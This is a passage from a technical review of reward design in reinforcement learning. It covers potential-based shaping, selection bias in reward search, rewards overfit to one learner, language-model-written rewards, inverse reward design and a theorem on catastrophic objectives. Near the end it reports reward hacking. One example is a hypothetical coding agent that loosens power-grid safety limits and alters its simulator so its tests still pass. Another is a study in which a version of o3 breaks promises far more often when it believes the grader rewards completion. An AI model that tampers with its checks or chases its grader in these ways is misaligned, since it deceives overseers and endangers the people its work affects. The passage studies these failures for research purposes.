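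### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Designers who want to help an agent without giving it a different goal can use potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to r_F for some potential Φ. For an agent that moves through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on in an endless life, the additions cancel out in pairs:

Σ_t γ^t [ γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) ] = −Φ(s_0)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the added rewards sum to a total that depends only on the starting state. The agent cannot influence that state, so the addition changes the value of all policies equally. Over a finite life, the total also includes a term for the final state, which the designer has to remove by setting the potential to 0 at the end. The designers of the bicycle-riding agent that learned to ride in circles could have used a potential that rises towards the goal. Without discounting, the agent would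 then have lost as much reward by riding away as it had gained by riding closer, and a full circle would have earned it nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any other kind of addition to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that other additions can be harmless in a particular environment. A simple example is a bonus too small to change any of the agent's choices.

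The guarantee concerns optimal policies, so it may not hold for an agent whose policy is suboptimal. Suppose the one-step planner in the keys-and-chests example receives r_F plus the change in a potential, with γ = 1. The potential is Φ while the planner holds a key and 0 otherwise, and it is set to 0 at the end of the planner's life. Before the last step, taking a key earns Φ, opening a chest earns 1 − Φ and eating a crumb earns 0.1.

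| Potential Φ for holding a key | What the one-step planner does | Total reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eats ten crumbs | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | takes five keys, opens five chests | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | takes one key, eats eight crumbs, opens a chest at the last step | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The planner reaches the highest possible fitness with a potential of 0.5, and any potential between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to the best behaviour. With a potential of 2, the planner loses more reward than it gains by opening a chest, so it keeps its key until the last step.

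In each row, the total reward equals fitness, so all three rewards are fitness-based in the strict sense and rank histories exactly as F does. A perfect planner would open five chests under any of them. The one-step planner's result depends on how the reward distributes fitness over the steps of the planner's life.

### Shaping and starting values

Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, first published in 2003, that a Q-learner behaves the same way if the designer leaves the reward unchanged and instead adds Φ(s) to the learner's initial Q-values.

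To see why, compare two learners with the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and has a table Q. The second receives the plain reward r, and each entry in its table is higher by Φ(s). After an action a that leads from s to s′, both learners correct their entry in proportion to an error:

- First learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)
- Second learner: r + γ max_b [ Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

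The two errors are equal, so both entries change by the same amount and the difference between the tables remains Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, or by how much.

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) explains that the proof holds only if the addition uses the agent's own discount factor and the agent chooses actions by the differences between their values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict and cites a proof that certain kinds of shaping make agents with a learned model more efficient.

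Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Suppose Φ(s) is the true optimal value of each state and every action has a predictable result. An optimal action then gets a shaped reward of 0, and every other action gets less. If the table also starts at 0, the entry for an optimal action stays at 0 and looks no better than the entries for actions the agent has not yet tried. The agent may have to try every action in a state before it settles on the right one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this effect on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. Starting the table slightly below 0 solves the problem, because the entry for an optimal action then rises above the others as soon as the agent tries it.

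### Where potentials fall short

Chess programs have long used a similar method. They look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the final position is. Sorg calls this estimate a leaf-evaluation heuristic, since the final positions are the leaves of the planner's search tree. He proves that it amounts to the same thing as a potential. Over a plan of H steps, the additions in potential-based shaping add up to

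γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

The second term is the same for every plan, so the planner's choice depends only on the potential of the plan's final state.

If a planner has an exact model and examines every possibility up to depth H, the optimal value of the final state accounts for everything beyond its horizon, so the planner acts optimally. No other form of reward could do better.

A potential cannot help if the planner is wrong about what happens along the way. Suppose a bird plans two steps ahead and can reach a worm through either of two squares. A fan usually blows the bird back from one of them, but the bird's model ignores the fan, so both routes look equally good. The routes start and end in the same places, so any potential adds the same amount to both. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for entering the windy square, the bird takes the other route.

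Sorg compared potentials with general rewards in random mazes of 5 by 5 squares. Each maze had eight pits that sent the agent back to the start, and 20% of the agent's moves did not go as intended. The planner sampled only two outcomes for each action, so its search tree contained sampling errors at every level. Sorg adjusted both kinds of reward with the same gradient method. The general rewards led to higher fitness than the potentials at each planning depth and came close to the best possible behaviour.

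He also tested potentials equal to the true optimal values. With these, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, because the deeper search tree allowed more sampling errors. Another planner, which simulated whole sequences of moves, did better with a potential adjusted to its weaknesses than with the true values.

The general rewards in the maze had many more adjustable numbers than the potentials, which may have helped them. In a second experiment, with Othello, each kind of reward had 64 weights, one for each square. A general reward scored the position after every move, while a potential-based one counted only the change in that score. The planner simulated 100 continuations per move and played against a fixed opponent that planned to the same depth with r_F:

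| Planning depth | General rewards compared with potentials |
|---|---|
| 2 | no better |
| 16 | better than all the potentials tested |
| 32 | best reward and best potential not statistically different |

Sorg expected the result at depth 2 because short plans leave little room for errors. He suspects that at depth 32, 100 continuations were too few for either kind of reward to correct the errors. These rewards are the best a search found and haven't been proven optimal. The advantage at depth 16 still fits the theory, which doesn't depend on the search.

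Keeping the optimal policies unchanged can also make a bonus less useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare, Forbes and colleagues tested three methods that modify an exploration bonus to keep the optimal policies unchanged. None did better than the unmodified bonus. The researchers then designed a method that corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best, and this did improve on the unmodified bonus.

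### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

An ordinary potential depends on the state of the environment. Lidayan and colleagues let it depend on the agent's whole history, so that it can also reflect what the agent has learned. The addition to the reward at step t is

γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

They prove that an agent that learns optimally across a distribution of environments will still do so after this addition, and that no other form of addition guarantees this. Their standard is close to that of the optimal reward problem, since it counts all the reward an agent earns while learning.

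Lidayan and colleagues tested an agent that could pull two levers a total of ten times. One lever paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent didn't know which was which. A second program adjusted the agent's learning strategy over many of these ten-pull lives, and it received a bonus based on how often the agent pulled the first lever that had paid out. When the bonus was used as a direct reward, the resulting agents stuck with that lever even when it was the wrong one, which has a 10% chance of happening if the first pull pays out. The program found good strategies sooner when the bonus was used as a potential instead, and it still arrived at the best one.

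For an agent that learns a single task, Lidayan and colleagues prove a similar result for potentials that have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential can rise only so far, so the bonus for a worse policy eventually becomes negligible. They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent explored more and still settled on the right lever. When the agent got a direct bonus for varying its recent choices, it kept switching between the right lever and the others.

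They also tested it in Mountain Car, where a car must first drive up the opposite slope to build enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. The designer's reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. When the agent also earned a reward for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using this distance as an ordinary potential prevented the problem but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. Lidayan and colleagues then replaced the distance with a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had reached so far. The car no longer lost reward when it rolled back, and the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus.

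## How well does a reward found by search serve the designer?

A search usually overestimates the expected fitness of the reward function it selects, because the candidates' ranking depends partly on luck. The reward may also work badly with a different learner from the one used in the search. More testing can reveal both problems. But if the fitness function leaves out something the designer wants, further tests with the same function will not reveal the omission.

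### Why the winning score is too high

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied what happens when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. In one of their examples, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because its error is usually positive.

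The excess grows with the number of candidates. The table gives it for candidates that are all equally good, measured in standard errors, the typical size of the error in one estimate:

| Number of candidates | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 2.2 |
| 80 (the standard setup of Eureka) | 2.4 |
| 54,000 (the box experiment) | 4.2 |

Suppose the number of meals in a life has a standard deviation of 100, and the designer averages 200 lives for each reward. The standard error is 100/√200, or about 7.1 meals. If r_F yields 500 meals on average and each of 54,000 other rewards yields 490, the highest score among the others will be about 490 + 4.2 × 7.1, or 520. The designer will choose the reward with that score, expecting to gain 20 meals per life over r_F, but will lose 10.

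This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the designer tests every reward in the same 200 environments, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, which favours no candidate. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates inflates the winner's score.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) traces the excess to individual rounds of testing. Let S_k be candidate k's total score so far and Y_k its score in the next round, with an average of 0. The next round raises the expected best total by

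E[max_k (S_k + Y_k)] − max_k S_k

Suppose two equally good candidates each score 1 or −1 at random in every round. If they are level, at least one scores 1 with probability 3/4, so the best total rises by 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 on average. If one leads by 2, the other can at most draw level, and the expected rise is 0. On average, the excess therefore grows only in rounds that start with the candidates level. After two rounds, the best total averages 0.75, or 0.375 per round, compared with 0.5 after one round.

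The remedy is to test the winner again, along with r_F, in environments and with random numbers that were not used in the search. The errors in the new scores are independent of the reward's selection, so the new average is unbiased. In the example, 10,000 fresh lives for each of the two rewards would reduce the standard error to 1 meal and show that the winner is worse than r_F. The search took 10.8 million lives, so this test adds less than 0.2% to the total. If the designer instead retests several finalists and picks the best, its new score is again biased by selection, and an unbiased estimate requires another fresh set of environments and random numbers.

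A designer who can't afford fresh tests can at least discount the score. Suppose the candidates' true expected fitness has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimate has a standard error of s. The best guess for a candidate with an estimate of x is then

μ + (x − μ) · τ² / (τ² + s²)

If τ equals s, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is luck.

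In one such test, Cardenoso and Caarls ran their own method and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks. During the search, every training run used the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then trained new agents with each final reward, using the old seed and four new ones. On average over the ten runs, the rewards from both methods did worse than the simulator's own reward on every task. With the new seeds, the best of their method's ten rewards beat the simulator's reward on three of the five tasks. However, they picked the best of ten by its score on those same seeds, so this result is probably too favourable.

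### Rewards that suit only one learner

Because the optimal reward depends on the agent, a reward that works with only one learner is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem if the designer later changes the learner, or uses the reward to compare learners. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call a reward r₁ overfit to a learner A₁ if another reward r₂ does worse with A₁ but better on average across a wider range of learners:

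J(r₁; A₁) > J(r₂; A₁), but E_A[J(r₁; A)] < E_A[J(r₂; A)]

They tested 5,196 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, in episodes of 200 steps. As before, rewards depend only on hunger and thirst, and fitness counts the steps without hunger. They ranked the rewards by the fitness agents accumulated over all of training, and compared the rankings for Q-learners with different settings. For a smaller set of 107 rewards, they also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks.

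| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning with discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning with discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning with learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

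The correlation here is Kendall's, the share of reward pairs that two learners rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means the learners rank 53.5% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

These correlations somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Each score averages only ten runs, and noise lowers a correlation. If many rewards barely work with any learner, their order is also a matter of chance. Individual cases are more convincing evidence of disagreement. One reward gave −1 in three of the four situations and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. Q-learners with this reward averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8, over 1,000 runs of 400,000 steps each.

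Another case shows how selection inflates a difference. Booth and colleagues singled out a reward with which DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger in ten runs and A2C averaged only 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The reward still worked much better with DDQN, but the gap had shrunk by almost half.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was r_F, which gives 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. A designer who had tuned a reward for DDQN and then switched to PPO or A2C would have done better to go back to r_F.

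Trial and error is the usual way to design rewards. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to train the best agent they could for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best. Nearly all used rewards other than the plain count of steps without hunger, although every available algorithm could learn from that count. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

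Booth and colleagues then trained PPO, A2C and DDQN agents with every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the final one. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had overfit. One participant tried a reward with which DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, but submitted one with which it averaged 1,031.

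The 68% figure warrants some caution. A run had a million steps, so the threshold was only 2% of the maximum, and a participant with four rewards had nine chances to reach it. Booth and colleagues also did not check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm. The figure shows that participants' choices often didn't carry over to other learners, but it doesn't show that participants had successfully tuned those choices to one learner.

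Most participants also made the more basic mistake of judging each situation separately, without considering that rewards add up. The optimal policy under the submitted reward was correct for 25 of the 30 when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. For example, one participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent receives 0.3 on most steps there, but −1 for each step it walks back from the food hungry and thirsty.

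A reward with the wrong optimal policy can still be good in the optimal reward problem, where a reward's value depends on what the agent actually achieves. The height reward for Acrobot was an example.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define two rewards, one to state the task and another, treated as a setting of the learner, to help it learn. Singh and colleagues proposed the same separation between fitness and reward. A designer who expects to change the learner can also search for the reward that gives the best average result across several learners. It is unclear how much this would help outside Hungry-Thirsty, the only task in the study.

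### What the fitness function leaves out

The optimal reward problem assumes that the fitness function F measures exactly what the designer wants. But F(h) may differ from W(h), the true value of a history h to the designer. An agent can then disappoint the designer because it falls short of the best possible fitness, or because high fitness is not what the designer wants. A better reward helps only with the shortfall in fitness.

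It can even make the result worse. Suppose that opening a chest in the keys-and-chests example also does damage that the designer would put at 1.2 but has left out of F. For the one-step planner:

| Reward function | Fitness F | True value W |
|---|---|---|
| r_F | 1 | 1 |
| r_F plus 0.5 for a key when it holds none | 5 | −1 |

The key bonus raises fitness by 4 and lowers the true value by 2. With r_F, the planner didn't look far enough ahead to reach the chests, which happened to protect the designer from the error in F.

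If F and W differ by at most ε on every possible history, replacing W with F changes the expected score of any reward by at most ε. The reward that is best for F therefore scores at most 2ε below the best possible reward when both are measured by W. But a designer can usually compare F with W only on histories that agents have already produced, and a new reward leads to new histories. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a reward function learned from data can have a small average error on that data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training moves the agent into situations that are rare in the data.

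### When language models write the rewards

The clearest recent evidence on this problem comes from systems in which a language model writes the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD. It expresses 14 published methods as different settings of one program, which makes them easier to compare. The methods differ, for example, in whether they use a benchmark score or another model's judgement to pick the best reward in each round.

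The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten involved a robot arm and five involved simple moving bodies. In four, a robot helped a patient, for instance by scratching an itch, and in two, a humanoid had to walk or crawl. Five methods tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

REvolve, which evolves separate populations of rewards, did best overall. It lost only on the humanoid tasks, to RDA, the method of Lee and colleagues. None of the other methods consistently beat another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected given that it had a tenth of the training budget. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

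The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training at which it earned the most of its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

The environment's source code, advice on reward design and a larger population of rewards brought no clear benefit. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one of their 95% intervals would still lie above zero by chance, so the four that do are unlikely to be luck alone.

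The researchers built two new methods by combining simple choices. They tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and called the last one ERA-U. It ranks rewards using a model's assessment of images of the trained agent. A variant, ERA-S, ranks them by the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with each environment. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second. Choosing a configuration on the four development tasks could have inflated the methods' results on those tasks, so the researchers repeated the ranking without them, and then without all seven tasks they had used at any point in development. Both methods kept their places, so selection on those tasks does not explain their lead.

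The search did not work by rediscovering the reference reward. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over the five rounds for every method tested. Rewards closer to the reference did not tend to produce better policies, and the correlations were −0.08 and 0.08 in the two groups of tasks examined. This fits the idea behind the optimal reward problem that the best reward to learn from need not resemble the measure of success.

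### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

To check what the scores were worth, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The completion ratings matched the scores well on some tasks and poorly on others:

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation of completion ratings with scores |
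|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.26 |

Of the 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The agents flailed forward. To check whether the training caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward, so the reward was at fault. In the scratching task, a policy with a good score pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, the weight of about 300 kilograms.

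These ratings are preliminary because there were only two raters, both authors who knew the study's purpose. They agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). On the humanoid tasks, though, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which left little room for disagreement and means that low scorers moved just as unnaturally as high scorers. The result therefore shows that a high score does not guarantee natural movement, but it does not show that optimizing the score made the movement worse.

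Whether unnatural movement is a failure depends on what the designer wants. The task descriptions did not specify a human gait, and flailing may be acceptable if the robot only has to cover ground. But nobody wants a robot to crush a patient's arm, and the designer may not think to rule that out before seeing it happen.

A model that judges images may not solve the problem. For high-scoring policies, the judge's completion ratings differed from the scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice as much as the human ratings did. Some of this difference may come from faults in the scores rather than in the judge. But the judge also rated some clips that hid the relevant details. The human raters noticed that these details were hidden, and the researchers made new clips.

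### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The optimal reward problem assumes a limited agent and a designer who knows what to measure. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a limited designer who may state the wrong reward, so its agent treats the stated reward as evidence of the designer's aims.

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. It does well when she tests it on maps with dirt and grass. After she deploys it, the robot comes to a field of lava, which her reward does not cover. If the robot optimizes that reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

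The key assumption is that the designer tends to state rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let u be her true aims, r̃ the reward she states and β a measure of her skill. Then

P(r̃ | u) ∝ exp(β E[u(h)]), where h is the history of an agent with reward r̃ in the training environment

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible u, given r̃. Alice's training maps have no lava, so the value of lava in u doesn't affect how well any stated reward works on them. Her stated reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about the value of lava as it was at the start.

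The robot also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 0.1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes 8 steps and avoids it. The robot considers three equally likely values for crossing the lava:

| Route | Lava worth 5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
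| Short | 14.6 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Long | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as it would if it took the reward literally, while one that maximises the worst case takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case, but they point out that this robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The method was tested on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used it entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had no category for lava and the robots had only raw sensor readings. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the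 target.

The method has to work out how the robot would have behaved under every other reward the designer might have stated. This is feasible only in small problems, and even there Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. They also assumed that the true aims are a weighted sum of known features and that the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern. Booth and colleagues' study supports the basic idea, since 11 of the 30 participants submitted rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones. It also suggests that people's errors are systematic, because so many participants ignored how rewards add up. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent reduces its uncertainty by asking the designer to compare rewards.

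A reward found by search can also mislead inverse reward design, which infers the designer's preferences from the reward. In Fish-or-Bait, for example, the optimal reward for a life of 20,000 steps penalised fish, the food the designer valued more than worms. Inverse reward design could explain this penalty if it modelled the agent as a slow learner with a short life. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the agent as nearly optimal, so their method would wrongly infer that the designer preferred worms.

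### When optimising a fixed measure ends in catastrophe

Most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed measure are harmless, and the designer can correct the measure afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the outcome would be much worse. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The agent's reward rises while the risk of a major blackout grows.

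A catastrophe is an expected value for the designer below some threshold V†. The range for V† comes from comparing two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about its environment, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. V₀ is the best expected value the designer can get from such an agent. The second is highly capable and maximises an arbitrary measure, so it may rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody. V̄ is the best expected value the designer can get from this agent, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result. V₀ is assumed to be well above V̄, and V† lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

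Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's aims that the measure must contain to avoid a catastrophe. In bits, it is

(1/p) · [ V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)) ], with b = V̄ + σ̄/2

The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome varies by environment, and p is the average of this probability over environments for the outcome where that average is largest. If p is small, any particular good outcome is probably out of the agent's reach, so the measure has to identify about 1/p good outcomes for the agent to be able to achieve one.

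With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the measure needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not an impossible amount of text. But a person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so supplying that information would take at least 2.3 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far higher. They suppose that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the measure would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and their conclusion that a safe measure is out of reach depends on them.

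The theorem also requires several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the measure before the agent learns about its environment and never revises it.
- The measure depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.
- Which outcomes the agent can reach has nothing to do with which ones are good.

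The least realistic assumption is that outcomes are unrelated in value, since a floor with one crumb is almost as good as a floor with none. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but the values of different groups must still be unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could remain enormous, and leave more realistic cases to future work.

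A designer who watches the agents during a reward search and corrects F does not fit the first assumption. An automated search with a fixed F comes closer to fitting it, with F as the measure and the search and the agent together as the optimiser. The theorem does not apply to the bounded agents in the experiments on optimal rewards, because they were far from finding the best policy. It becomes more relevant as agents and searches improve.

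Another theorem concerns agents that optimise less hard. The agent chooses the policy that maximises λ times its expected score, minus a penalty for departing from harmless default policies, so a small λ keeps it close to the defaults. However little information the measure may contain, some measure and some λ let the agent do better than V₀, provided that the defaults are not all equally good. The theorem does not give a way to find that λ. The result is consistent with the example of the damaging chests, in which the short-sighted planner served the designer better than a more effective agent would have.

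### What the agent comes to pursue

Even a perfect fitness function scores only behaviour, so it gives the same score to two agents that behave identically in every environment the designer considers. One may have learned to do the task and the other to do whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, which stated either that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means or that it rewarded honesty. They then gave the copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that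 the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.
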